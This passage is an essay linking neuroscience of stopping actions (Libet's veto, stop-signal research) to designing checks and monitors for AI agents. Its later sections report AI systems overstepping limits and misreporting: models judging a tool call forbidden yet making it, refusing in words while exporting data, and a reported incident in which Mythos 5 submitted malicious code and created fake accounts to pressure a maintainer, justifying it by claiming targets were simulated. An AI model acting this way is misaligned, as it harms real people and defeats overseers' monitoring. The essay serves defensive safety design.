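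Competition between actions also removes the need for a supervisor. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek has proposed that the brain prepares several possible actions at once, and that they compete as information about them arrives. In recordings he made with John Kalaska, cells in monkeys' premotor cortex represented two possible reaches simultaneously until a cue showed which one was correct. Many regions can favour one action or another, so no single region has to compare them all and choose one.

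Recordings from mice fit this view. In 2025, the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories, published recordings from more than 600,000 neurons across 279 brain areas in 139 mice. The mice turned a small wheel to move a pattern on a screen, and activity related to their choices appeared across much of the brain. Nautilus reports that another mouse study, from the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, found that functions of the prefrontal cortex came from networks that cross the boundaries between its areas. These results don't prove that every active area helps to decide, because some may only receive signals about a decision made elsewhere or respond to the movement itself.

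The homunculus problem *carries over* to AI agents, because it concerns what counts as an explanation and doesn't depend on how brains work. A developer who adds a "supervisor" model to recognise dangerous actions still has to explain how it recognises them. For the customer database, the supervisor would need information about whether a backup exists. A second language model with the same information as the first would lack this too, even if its instructions call it a supervisor. The system with 25 claimed cognitive mechanisms showed that this problem is easy to miss. Developers should be able to state what information any overseer receives, how it reaches a decision and how often it is wrong.

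### Preparing to stop

People can prepare to stop before any signal appears, which psychologists call proactive control, or stop in response to a signal, which they call reactive control. A driver uses proactive control when slowing down near a school, and reactive control when braking because a child has run into the road.

Aron and colleagues think the right inferior frontal gyrus contributes to both. They recorded activity there when patients expected a stop signal that never came, but it was closely timed to the patients' responses in only two of five patients. In another experiment, brief electrical pulses to the region slowed people's responses, especially when they needed to be ready to stop. Swick and Chatham point out that stimulating this area can cause visual hallucinations, which could also disrupt the task. Aron and colleagues reply that they used only two short pulses, much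 less than the stimulation that causes hallucinations.

Kemp and colleagues' 2026 experiment gives a hint that the pre-supplementary motor area helps people prepare to stop. In about 40% of successful stops, muscles began to contract but relaxed in time to prevent a button press. The area was more active when there was no such contraction, whether the signal meant stop or ignore. Kemp and colleagues suggest that people may have been suppressing the movement in advance on these trials. But the recordings measured blood oxygen, which changes several seconds after the brain activity that causes the change, so they can't show whether the suppression began before the signal.

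Preparation is useful for agents because it can work even if nobody notices the dangerous command. Before an agent starts to free disk space, the harness could back up the customer database or remove the agent's permission to delete it. As a lesson from the brain, though, preparation is *metaphor only*, because security engineers have long set limits on programs before running them. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed the principle of least privilege, which is to give each program only the permissions it needs.

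### A planner with a monitor

The planner by Mondal and colleagues is a good test of what a brain-inspired overseer adds, because they measured its performance with and without each of several parts. They started from the observation that language models planning a route often went through doors that didn't exist, although the models could tell that these moves were impossible when asked about them separately.

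The planner therefore uses a separate language model call for each job. Besides the Actor and the Monitor, it has modules that set a subgoal, predict the result of each move, estimate how far that result is from the goal, and determine when the task is finished. The planner compares possible moves by looking two steps ahead.

Mondal and colleagues tested the planner on finding routes between rooms, the Tower of Hanoi, logistics and block-stacking problems, and questions that take several steps to answer. They presented the Tower of Hanoi as lists of numbers so the model couldn't just recall the familiar puzzle. With GPT-4, the planner solved 74% of the three-disk problems, compared with 46% for GPT-4 with two worked examples. In a disguised version of the block-stacking problems, it solved 27%, compared with 11% for the best simpler method. It did worse than GPT-4 with examples when the rewards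 in a route-finding task changed partway through, solving 48% compared with 54%.

They then removed one part at a time and tested the planner on the three-disk problems again:

| Version of the planner | Problems solved | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 74% | 0% |
| Without subgoals | 50% | 0% |
| Without looking ahead | 32% | 0% |
| Without the Monitor | 27% | 31% |

Removing the Monitor hurt the planner's performance most. Without it, the planner did worse than GPT-4 given two examples, so the other modules didn't help when nothing caught illegal moves. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the planner needed about 43 calls to it for each three-disk problem, so the results are better evidence for the value of each module than for how well agents plan today.

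Even when the Monitor works, checking that moves are legal doesn't ensure that the planner solves the problem. On four-disk problems, the planner made no illegal moves but solved only 24%. Mondal and colleagues examined one run of the three-disk problems and found that the Monitor had made no mistakes in the six failures. The other modules had proposed or chosen legal moves that didn't lead to a solution, and in five of the six the planner had got stuck in a loop. With a smaller model, Llama3-70B, 2% of moves were illegal despite the Monitor.

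The Tower of Hanoi has only two rules about legal moves, and both are in the Monitor's instructions. A few lines of ordinary code could apply them without error. A monitor for the customer database would need a suitable rule and also information about whether a backup exists.

Mondal and colleagues compare the Monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps detect conflict between possible responses. But the Monitor does a different job, because a move can break the rules even when no other move competes with it. The planner's history also suggests that the brain label matters little, since the early and published versions of the paper list the same five functions. The early version, *A Prefrontal Cortex-inspired Architecture for Planning in Large Language Models*, attributed planning to modules in the prefrontal cortex. The 2025 journal version, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture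 to improve planning with LLMs*, refers more loosely to processes associated with specific brain regions.

Naming a module "prefrontal" is *metaphor only*. The name doesn't give the module judgement, and researchers haven't found a region of the real prefrontal cortex that judges actions the way the name implies.

### Finding the cases that matter

Choo and colleagues' study suggests that developers should find out whether a check is missing dangerous actions or misjudging them before they try to improve it. Suppose a gate never examines 16% of dangerous actions and wrongly allows 10% of those it does examine. Its overall miss rate is:

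0.16 + 0.84 × 0.10 = 0.244

Halving the judgement errors would lower this to about 20%, while halving the share of actions the gate never examines would lower it to about 17%. For example, a better classifier in Claude Code would do little to prevent damage from edits to project files, because the harness lets most of those edits through unchecked.

Better detection won't always help, though. Most of the misses Anthropic examined were mistakes about the user's consent, not failures to recognise the danger.

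The lesson of investing in detection also applies to agents, but their detectors need to look for different signals. The brain's fast detection system responds to events that are sudden, rare or relevant to the task, such as a tone or a burst of steam. A dangerous tool call can look ordinary, since agents delete folders all the time. An alarm for unusual commands might miss the deletion of the customer database and interrupt the user over a harmless command that the agent had never used before. The harness should instead assess how serious the consequences could be, for example by checking whether the command destroys data, whether a backup exists and whether other people rely on what it changes.

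## The conscious veto and the last moment at which it can work

In the stopping experiments so far, people had to stop when they heard a tone or saw a colour change. A person can also decide against an urge to act without any signal, as the woman might when she feels like reaching for her tea. Benjamin Libet, a neurophysiologist in San Francisco, argued in the 1980s that people can do this in the last fifth of a second before they would move. His experiments also seemed to show that the brain starts an action before the person is aware of intending it, so this conscious veto would be the only part of free will left.

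### Libet's experiment and argument

Before people make a movement at a time they choose, the voltage over the movement areas of the brain slowly becomes more negative. This change, called the readiness potential, is only a few millionths of a volt, so researchers align many recordings to the moment of movement and average them.

*Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) compared the start of this potential with the moment when people became aware of wanting to move. Five people watched a spot of light that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds. They flexed a hand whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. Each series had 40 movements.

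The potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscles became active, or about 1,050 milliseconds before if people said they had planned ahead. They said they felt the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement. When they used the clock to time a touch on the skin, they placed it about 50 milliseconds too early, so the corrected time for the urge is 150 milliseconds before the movement.

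Libet (1999), in *Do We Have Free Will?*, builds an argument on these times:

1. The readiness potential marks the point at which the brain starts the action.
2. People become aware of the intention 350 to 400 milliseconds later.
3. Awareness therefore can't be what starts the action.
4. The movement hasn't happened yet when awareness arrives, so the person can still veto it.

In the last 50 milliseconds before a movement, the motor cortex has already sent its command towards the muscles (Lavazza, 2016, *Free Will and Neuroscience*). If awareness arrives 150 milliseconds before the movement, that leaves about 100 milliseconds for a veto.

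Even if all four steps are right, they apply to a narrow kind of decision. Cheron and Cebolla (2026), in *The performance of mind*, point out that the participants had consciously decided to move when they agreed to take part. Only the exact timing of the movement reached awareness late.

### Does the potential mark a decision?

*Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (Guggisberg and Mottaz, 2013) lists reasons to doubt that the readiness potential marks the start of an action. Similar potentials appear before people decide not to move. In one experiment, a similar potential began at least 600 milliseconds before a cue told people which button to press, when they couldn't yet know which hand to use. Some self-chosen movements have no such potential. Asking people to watch for their own decisions also makes the readiness potential start earlier, so Libet's instructions may have widened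 the gap he measured.

Other brain signals give very different answers about when preparation starts:

| Brain signal | Timing compared with reported awareness |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential | Starts about 350 ms earlier |
| Difference between the two sides of the brain, which shows which hand will move | Starts about 450 ms earlier |
| Firing of single cells in the frontal lobe | Predicts the decision with over 80% accuracy 700 ms earlier |
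| Patterns of blood oxygen | Predict left or right with 55–60% accuracy up to 7 seconds earlier |
| Fast oscillations in the motor cortex | Differ between the hands at about the same time |

A prediction that is right 60% of the time, when chance is 50%, suggests that the brain favours one option but hasn't yet decided. Guggisberg and Mottaz suggest that the early signals may come from conscious weighing of the options, which people don't mention because they report only the final moment in the clock task. The single-cell predictions are harder to explain this way because they are much more accurate. But a prediction made 700 milliseconds ahead doesn't show that the person could no longer stop.

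*An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) offered a different explanation of the readiness potential. Brain activity may drift up and down at random, and a person who has no reason to move at any particular moment moves when it happens to cross a threshold. Averaging only the periods before movements then produces a steady build-up. Similarly, a river's average level over the days before each flood rises smoothly, even though the river often rose at other times and fell back.

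In their model, activity x changes in each small time step Δt by:

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here, I is a weak, steady push towards moving, k is a leak that pulls high activity back down, ξ is a new random number at each step, and c sets the size of the noise. With the published values (I = 0.11, k = 0.5, c = 0.1), activity settles around I/k = 0.22 and varies with a standard deviation of c/√(2k) = 0.10. The threshold is 0.298, less than one standard deviation above that level, so ordinary fluctuations soon reach it.

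Schurger and colleagues chose these values to match how long people waited before moving, but the same values also reproduced the shape of the readiness potential almost exactly (r² = 0.96) in the 14 people who had one. The model also led to a new prediction, that people who have to move as soon as they hear a click at a random time should react fastest when their activity is already near the threshold. A second experiment confirmed that a slow negative drift came before the click on the fastest third of trials, compared with the slowest third. The drift couldn't have been preparation for the click, because people had no way to predict when it would come.

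On this account, the brain commits to the movement only about 150 milliseconds beforehand, which is also when people in the experiment reported the urge, so it makes no unconscious decision half a second earlier. Schurger and colleagues say a veto may still be possible after the commitment. They compare committing to tipping the first domino in a row, after which someone could still remove one of the last.

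Noise may not be the whole explanation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had people wait for a target and let them skip the wait whenever they liked. Brain activity became more similar from trial to trial before these freely chosen skips than before instructed skips. This suggests that some consistent process precedes a self-chosen action. The noise model could reproduce this pattern only with the added assumption that the noise shrinks.

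The readiness potential may also have little to do with important decisions. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* (Liljenström, 2021) discusses an experiment in which Uri Maoz and colleagues had people choose between charities. The potential appeared when the choice made no difference to the charities but not when it decided where the money went. Flexing a hand for no reason is therefore a doubtful model for choices people make for reasons, such as approving a deletion.

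### How well can people time an intention?

Reading the clock also introduces error. On Libet's clock, 50 milliseconds is only 7 degrees of the circle. *Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026) reviews more than a century of experiments with such clocks. People tend to remember a moving pointer as further along than it was, and the pointer's speed changes their reports. Researchers can compare the reported time of a tone with its true time, but they can't do this for an intention. Libet's correction is therefore valid only if people misjudge the time of an urge by the same amount as the time of a touch.

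Events after a movement can also change when people say they intended it. Lavazza describes an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the pre-supplementary motor area, 200 milliseconds after people moved, led them to place their intention earlier. In another, a tone followed each button press by 5 to 60 milliseconds, and the longer the delay, the later people said they had intended to press. People therefore seem to work out partly in hindsight when they intended to act. However, *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action* (Shum, Galang and Brass, 2025) found no such effect from moderate changes to bodily feedback. Still, errors of tens of milliseconds matter a great deal because the supposed window for a veto is only 100 milliseconds long.

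Newer experiments avoid the clock by interrupting people before they move. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) asked 24 students to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. If a tone sounded first, they had to hold still and say whether they had been preparing to press. They said yes on 27% of these trials, said no on 40% and were unsure on 9%. On the other 24%, they pressed within 200 milliseconds of the tone, apparently because the tone came too late for them to stop.

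Before the tone, the readiness potential was no stronger when people said they had been preparing than when they said they hadn't, but it was stronger when they failed to stop. Earlier studies had linked the potential to awareness, and Gavenas and colleagues reproduced that link by counting the failed stops as trials with reported preparation. In the model that fitted their results best, people's answers depended on how brain activity changed just after the tone. If that is right, asking people whether they had been preparing partly shapes the awareness being measured.

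In *Action fluency and conscious intention*, Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026) found the opposite in a more natural task. Fifty-one people typed as many words as they could from a category such as animals, and a tone sometimes interrupted them between words. When the tone came 1.1 to 1.3 seconds before the expected start of the next word, they had a 50% chance of reporting that they were about to type. In the 26 people with usable brain recordings, the potential before the tone was stronger when they reported an intention.

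The two tasks may measure different things. A person who has thought of "giraffe" knows what to type next, but may not yet feel an urge to move a finger. Huang and colleagues also had to estimate when each interrupted word would have started, and in the first experiment the uncertainty range for the 1.1-second figure was 0.4 to 1.8 seconds. Still, if people can know what they are about to do a full second ahead, awareness sometimes comes early enough to start an action, and people have much longer than 100 milliseconds to consciously veto one. But they may need someone to ask them what they are about to do. Huang and colleagues draw on a theory in which a question can make people aware of an intention well before they would notice it on their own.

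### Vetoing on instruction

Libet ran separate trials, reported in 1985, to show that people can veto an action. People prepared to move when the spot reached an agreed position on the clock, then cancelled the movement 100 to 200 milliseconds before the spot got there. A potential built up as usual and faded shortly before the agreed time. Libet had to fix the time in advance because a vetoed movement produces no muscle activity to align the recordings with.

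The philosopher Alfred Mele objects that these people never intended to move. They knew from the start that they would call the movement off, and a person can't intend to do something at noon while planning not to do it then, so there was no intention for them to veto. At most, they prepared as if to move and then stopped preparing.

Libet could reply that people in the ordinary trials sometimes reported a spontaneous urge that they had suppressed. These cases are closer to a real veto, but the only evidence for them is what people reported. The instructed trials do show that a build-up needn't end in movement. *Free will beyond confusion* (2026) notes that Libet always regarded the potential as the start of a process that might not be completed. But Mele's objection also weakens the first step of the argument, because if a similar potential builds up in people who don't intend to move, its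 presence can't show that the brain has decided to move.

### A duel with a computer

In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues in Berlin published an experiment in which they interrupted movements that people really intended to make. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review of the group's work by Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016), describes the experiment. Ten people played a game against a computer. They won a point by pressing a button on the floor with one foot while a light was green, and lost a point if they pressed after it turned red.

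In the first stage, the light turned red at random times. The team used the brain recordings from this stage to train a program to recognise the activity that comes before a movement. In the next two stages, the program monitored each person's brain activity live and turned the light red when it predicted a press. Sensors on the calf recorded when the muscle became active.

| Outcome | Random red lights | Predicted red lights |
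|---|---|---|
| Button pressed while the light was green | About 2 in 3 | About 1 in 3 |
| Button pressed after the light turned red | Very rare | About 20% |
| Leg began to move, but the person stopped before pressing | Very rare | About 15% |
| Red light and no sign of movement | About 30% | About 30% |

The last row is ambiguous. The program may have raised a false alarm, or the person may have cancelled the movement before any muscle became active. To find out, the team made 40% of the trials in the later stages silent, so the computer recorded its prediction but left the light green. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the leg moved. When the light did turn red that early, people almost never moved, so they must have been cancelling movements they would otherwise have made. A second sign of preparation, a drop in certain brain rhythms, appeared on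 the ambiguous trials but not on trials with random red lights.

Schultze-Kraft and colleagues put the point of no return at about 200 milliseconds before the leg muscle became active. If the light changed later than that, it was too late to keep the movement from starting, but people could sometimes still stop before pressing the button. According to *Probing for Intentions*, Matsuhashi and Hallett put the point of no return at 130 milliseconds in an earlier experiment.

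The 200 milliseconds must also include the time needed to see a red light and react to it. In the finger experiments described earlier, muscle activity began to fall about 160 milliseconds after a stop signal. If the foot is about as quick, most of the 200 milliseconds is this reaction time, and the movement may become unstoppable much later than the measured point of no return. A veto from within wouldn't need time to see a light, so it might still work after that point, but the experiment can't test this.

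The experiment shows that people can cancel a self-chosen movement after the readiness potential has begun, which Libet's argument requires. It can't show that consciousness stops the movement, because the stop signal came from outside the person.

From the typing experiment, Huang and colleagues estimate a much earlier point of no return, 600 to 800 milliseconds before the action, because some people went on typing their next word after the tone when they should have been answering a question. They judged this by eye from the spread of response times, and switching from typing to answering a question is slower than freezing at a red light. Still, the difference suggests that the point of no return depends on the action.

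### Choosing not to act

In 2007, Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard studied stopping without an outside signal, which they called intentional inhibition. People in a brain scanner prepared to press a key at a time of their choice, and on some trials chose to cancel at the last moment. *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action*, a review of imaging studies, reports that an area of the frontal cortex near the midline was more active when they cancelled than when they pressed. Another review, *What makes the dorsomedial frontal cortex active during reading the mental states*, notes that a similar area is active when gamblers decide to stop chasing their losses.

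Mele's objection applies here too. Participants had instructions to cancel some of the time, so they may have decided to cancel before they began to prepare a movement. A person lying still in a scanner looks the same whether they cancelled a movement or never prepared one.

Later experiments tried to create a stronger urge to act. Schel, Kühn and colleagues (2014), in *Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition*, gave the same people an ordinary stop-signal task and a task in which they chose whether to act on a strong tendency to respond. *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action* reports that this kind of task involves the pre-supplementary motor area and parietal and prefrontal regions on both sides of the brain. Choosing not to act therefore doesn't seem to depend on a single veto area. More activity in any of these areas doesn't show that awareness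 stopped the action, since unconscious processes could produce both the activity and the feeling of having decided. Whether a veto itself has unconscious causes is a separate dispute.

The evidence supports part of Libet's position. People can cancel a movement late in its preparation, and they can do so by their own choice. No experiment has shown that becoming aware of a coming movement allows them to cancel it.

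### Approving an agent's action

A person who approves an AI agent's commands seems to do something like Libet's veto. The agent has already prepared an action when the person becomes aware of it, and the person can cancel it before it happens.

However, the person is reading a description of what another system proposes to do, rather than noticing an urge of their own. Whether they decide well depends on what the description contains and how carefully they read it. Someone can be aware of a command to delete a folder without knowing that the folder holds the only copy of the customer database. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were presumably conscious of what was on their screens, yet they approved most of the dangerous commands.

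An agent also doesn't need to be conscious to call off its own action. A model can write that it is about to delete a folder, then propose compressing old logs instead. Developers can measure how often this happens without settling whether the model is aware of anything. As a guide to vetting agents, the conscious veto is *metaphor only*, because neuroscientists haven't established that awareness causes the veto, and the design of a gate wouldn't change if they did.

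### Moving the point of no return

The timing of a veto is more useful to engineers. A check on an AI agent has to finish before the action becomes irreversible, just as a person can stop their foot from pressing a button only up to a certain point. In people, that point depends on nerves and muscles that nobody can redesign, but engineers can often choose where it lies in software.

| Action | Usual point of no return | How engineers can move it |
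|---|---|---|
| Deleting a folder | When the command starts removing files | Keep deleted files recoverable for a week |
| Changing a database | When the database makes the change permanent | Leave the change provisional until a check has finished |
| Sending an email | When the mail server passes it on | Hold it for a few minutes |
| Publishing a password | When a stranger can first copy it | They can't, though they can cancel the password |

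Keeping an action reversible for longer can replace a hold. A monitor that takes half an hour to raise an alert would have been far too slow to stop the nine-second deletion at PocketOS unless the harness had held the command first. If the cloud provider had kept deleted data for a week, the same monitor could have raised the alert while the data was still recoverable, and the agent wouldn't have had to wait.

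Moving files to a recycle bin keeps them recoverable but doesn't free disk space. If the task is to free space, the agent may then propose emptying the bin. That step is irreversible, so the harness has to check it as strictly as it would have checked a permanent deletion at the start. The harness could also move the files to another disk, which frees the space and keeps the data recoverable.

Acting on early signals saves time but brings the point of no return forward. Blankertz and colleagues describe a system that uses brain and muscle signals to detect that a driver is about to brake in an emergency. In a simulator, it could have started braking about 130 milliseconds sooner, which would shorten the stopping distance at 100 kilometres an hour by 3.66 metres. But the driver might have been about to swerve instead. They warn against triggering critical actions from early signals, because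 this removes the last chance to reconsider. A harness makes the same trade-off when it saves a few seconds by starting a command before its check has finished. This can be safe for a command that only reads files, but not for a deletion.

The lesson of placing the check before the point of no return *carries over with a change*, because software designers can move the point as well as the check. They already do this with recycle bins, backups and provisional database changes. Developers could also measure where the point lies by adapting the Berlin experiment. They could run an agent's deletion on a copy of the data, send stop orders at different moments and record when the orders no longer save everything. They could leave some runs uninterrupted, like the silent trials, to see what the agent would have done. Without those runs, a developer who finds the folder intact can't tell whether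 the stop order saved it or the agent was never going to delete it.

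## Independence: whether a check can stand apart from what it checks

A check that finishes before the point of no return can still fail if it makes the same mistake as the process it checks. Libet's theory of the conscious veto has a version of this problem. He argued that unconscious brain activity starts an action, which the person can then consciously call off. But if unconscious activity produces the wish to act, it may also produce the veto.

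### The regress objection

On this view, a veto is one more unconscious choice that the person becomes aware of afterwards. Adding another conscious decision to approve the veto wouldn't help, because that decision would need a cause too, and so on without end. Libet's own research made the objection hard to dismiss, because he had found that the brain needs about half a second of activity to produce awareness. A veto has to happen within about a tenth of a second of the urge reaching awareness. If awareness of the veto also takes half a second to develop, the brain activity leading to the veto must begin before the person is aware of any urge.

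In 1999, Libet replied that a veto might not need unconscious causes. He described the veto as a control function, distinct from becoming aware of a wish. He argued that no theory of mind and brain logically requires earlier brain activity to determine what this function does, and that no experiment had shown that it does. He also distinguished awareness of a decision from its content. Unconscious processes might supply the reasons for and against acting without determining whether the person vetoes the action.

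Velmans, in *Preconscious Free Will*, argues more simply that an unconscious veto is still the person's own choice. The unconscious processes behind an ordinary decision weigh options, needs and likely consequences, and they are as much a part of the person as consciousness is. Libet had already rejected this idea. He thought an unconscious veto would be no different from what people do during an epileptic seizure, which society doesn't hold them responsible for because they can't consciously control it.

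Velmans also points out that the timing is odd. In Libet's experiment, about 350 milliseconds of brain activity came before a simple wish to flex the wrist. A veto on social or personal grounds is at least as complicated, since the person has to remember or imagine what might happen. Yet if no unconscious activity prepares the veto, the person has to make the whole decision in 150 milliseconds or less.

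Velmans cites experiments on keeping still as possible evidence of unconscious preparation. When children managed to lift one finger without moving the others, the voltage before the movement was more positive than when other fingers moved too. Rifle shooters showed a similar positive shift while steadying their aim before pulling the trigger. Libet answered that the shooters' steadying movements were probably responses to feedback from their muscles and tendons, and that neither result was directly relevant to vetoes. His second point seems fair, because keeping the other fingers still is different from cancelling the movement itself.

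### Brain activity before a decision to hold back

In *There Is No Free Won’t*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) tested the objection more directly. Each participant did 560 trials, in which a coloured circle appeared shortly after a warning sign. Depending on the circle's colour, they were to press a key as fast as possible (240 trials), press it after the shortest possible delay (80), choose freely between these two (160) or not press at all (80). They earned money for fast presses on the instructed trials, which encouraged them to prepare a press every time. The researchers used a delay instead of a full veto so that they could time a response after every choice. They counted the slower half of each person's free responses as delayed.

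As people prepare to respond, the voltage at the top of the head becomes more negative. In the 13 people with usable recordings, this change was larger before free choices to press quickly than before free choices to delay. The difference appeared before the circle did, when people didn't yet know they would have a choice. There was no such difference on instructed trials, presumably because the circle determined what people did. Filevich and colleagues conclude that "free won't may be no more free than free will."

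People took about 90 milliseconds longer on free trials than on instructed ones, which suggests that they were still deciding when the circle appeared. Their sequences of choices also passed a test for randomness, so they probably weren't following a fixed pattern. The result would be much less interesting if they had chosen beforehand.

The statistics are weak, however. The researchers examined three periods of 50 milliseconds before the circle and found the effect in two, with p values of 0.041 and 0.016. A standard correction for three tests requires a value below 0.017, so only the second result would pass, and narrowly. Some slow presses may also reflect wandering attention rather than restraint, although Filevich and colleagues argue that lapses in attention are usually much shorter than the 600 milliseconds that separated quick and delayed presses.

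Even if the effect is real, it is a difference between averages and doesn't show that anyone could predict a single choice. It is therefore compatible with Libet's claim that earlier activity influences a veto without determining it. Filevich and colleagues also expect earlier activity to matter less when people have a strong reason to choose one way, as the woman does when she sees steam. Still, Libet could no longer say that no experimental evidence counted against him. Lavazza cites this research to argue that a decision to hold back can't be completely different from a decision to act.

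### How a veto with causes can be useful

The regress objection threatens Libet's idea of free will, but a veto can be useful even if it has causes. A smoke alarm works because smoke causes it to sound. Similarly, a veto is useful if danger makes it more likely. Adding it to another check helps if it catches dangerous actions that the other check misses. For safety, independence therefore means that the two checks make different mistakes.

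Suppose two checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and either can block an action by itself. A dangerous action gets through only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If their errors are independent, the second check misses 10% of what the first missed, so 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% gets through. If they miss exactly the same actions, 10% gets through and the second check adds nothing. For cases in between, let m be the miss rate of each check and ρ the correlation between their misses:

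P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m) = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 10.0% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of dangerous actions that get through.

Very different checks can make some of the same mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, the testers blocked 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier caught (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). One likely reason is that some commands look harmless to both people and language models.

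### What the brain's layers share

The brain has several ways to hold back an action, but they share inputs. The striatum and the subthalamic nucleus both receive signals from the cortex, so if the woman doesn't notice the steam, neither receives the warning. The pause and cancel stages that Schmidt and Berke proposed have the same weakness, because both fail if the rat doesn't hear the noise.

Different ways of stopping also share parts of the circuit. The subthalamic nucleus seems to help people stop one hand, stop both hands, and slow down on hard choices, so a fault there could weaken several kinds of restraint at once.

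Dopamine also trains both the cortex, which proposes plans, and the striatum, which releases them. If a rat eats safely from an unset trap for several nights, its cortex learns to propose approaching the trap, and its striatum learns to release that plan. Both lessons are wrong once someone sets the trap. The brain's layers share inputs, parts and training, which is good reason not to assume that they are independent, though it doesn't show how often they fail together.

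The brain also has no obvious need for a defence against deception by one of its own parts. The parts of an animal's brain all survive or die together, so natural selection would rarely favour a part that deceived the others, or a check designed to catch one. When part of the brain does act against the person's wishes, awareness may not be enough to stop it. Libet mentions alien hand syndrome, in which damage near the midline of the frontal lobe can leave a patient with a hand that unbuttons a shirt while the patient is trying to button it.

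An AI agent's checks may face deliberate deception, either by an attacker who has planted instructions or by a model with a goal of its own. This changes the arithmetic, because the 1% figure applies to dangerous actions that occur by accident. An attacker can keep searching for an action that both checks miss. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

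1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

### Judging an action forbidden and preferring it anyway

A person can know that an action is wrong and do it anyway, and language models can behave in a similar way. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Says Block, Still Acts*, using three models with 24 to 32 billion parameters whose internal activity they could read and change. They gave each model scenarios in which a tool call was possible but broke a stated rule. In one version the model had to judge whether to allow or block the call, and in the other it had to choose among several calls, including the forbidden one. Sometimes a model judged that the call should be blocked but still preferred it to the alternatives.

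The models' internal activity still contained information about the danger when they switched from judging to choosing. The researchers trained a simple detector to recognise unsafe calls from a model's internal activity while it was judging, then used the same detector while the model was choosing. At its best, the detector scored between 0.76 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

But the activity behind the judgment had little influence on the choice. Chen and colleagues changed the models' internal activity, which pushed their judgments strongly towards blocking. At the main strength they tested, this moved the models' preferences only 1% to 4% as much as a change designed to affect the choice directly. The result was similar when a model wrote its judgment before choosing an action in the same conversation. With the written judgment fixed at "block", strengthening the activity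 behind it had no more effect on the later choice than a random change of the same size.

The written judgment can still matter. In one of the models, Mistral, swapping in activity from a scenario with the opposite rule strongly changed the choice when it also switched the written word between "allow" and "block", but hardly changed it when the word stayed the same. So asking an agent to write down its judgment may help, even if a stronger internal danger signal doesn't. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the models preferred each call but didn't let them carry any out, so the experiment is better evidence of how judgment and action can separate than of how often they do in practice.

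### Refusing in words while calling the tool

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested what models do when someone tries to trick them into misusing their tools. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools for work in fields such as medicine, finance and law. In one example, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules, but also queried clinical data and exported a document it wasn't allowed to export.

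The test compared three sets of instructions. The strictest told the model to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and to explain its refusal instead of going ahead if a request seemed to break the rules. In effect, this asked the agent to veto itself. Even so, in 219 cases a model refused in words but still made the forbidden call, and all six models did this at least once. That is roughly 5% of the about 4,500 attempted tricks the design includes under these instructions.

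Some of the 219 cases may be less contradictory than they seem. Cartagena and Teixeira looked for a refusal only in the model's final message, after all its tool calls, so a model could have fetched the records, realised what they were and declined to share them. That would protect the patients' privacy to some extent, but a late refusal can't undo a tool call that has already deleted a database.

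A low rate of such contradictions isn't necessarily good either, because a model that never refuses can't contradict itself. The share of runs in which a model made no forbidden call is a better measure of safety. This share varied with the instructions by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tested software that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. The software reduced leaks in all six models, even though the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. Its protection therefore didn't depend on the models following the rules.

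### The Institute's replay of an attack

The most serious example comes from a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In a security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The Institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The Institute says this caused no real-world harm.

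*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simulation that recreated the situation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

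The simulation let the researchers repeat the attack safely, but it also makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that concludes its targets are simulated is sometimes right, as it was here. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment, because the model's reasons were invalid and the same kind of reasoning had led it to target real people in July.

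The replay also suggests that a second opinion from the same model can be useful. When asked directly, Mythos 5 often recognised harm that it ignored while pursuing its task. A harness that sent the model that question separately, and blocked the action if the answer was "harmful", might have stopped some of the attacks. But a checker that read the agent's claim that everyone involved was simulated might have believed it. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder.

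### Removing an agent's veto component

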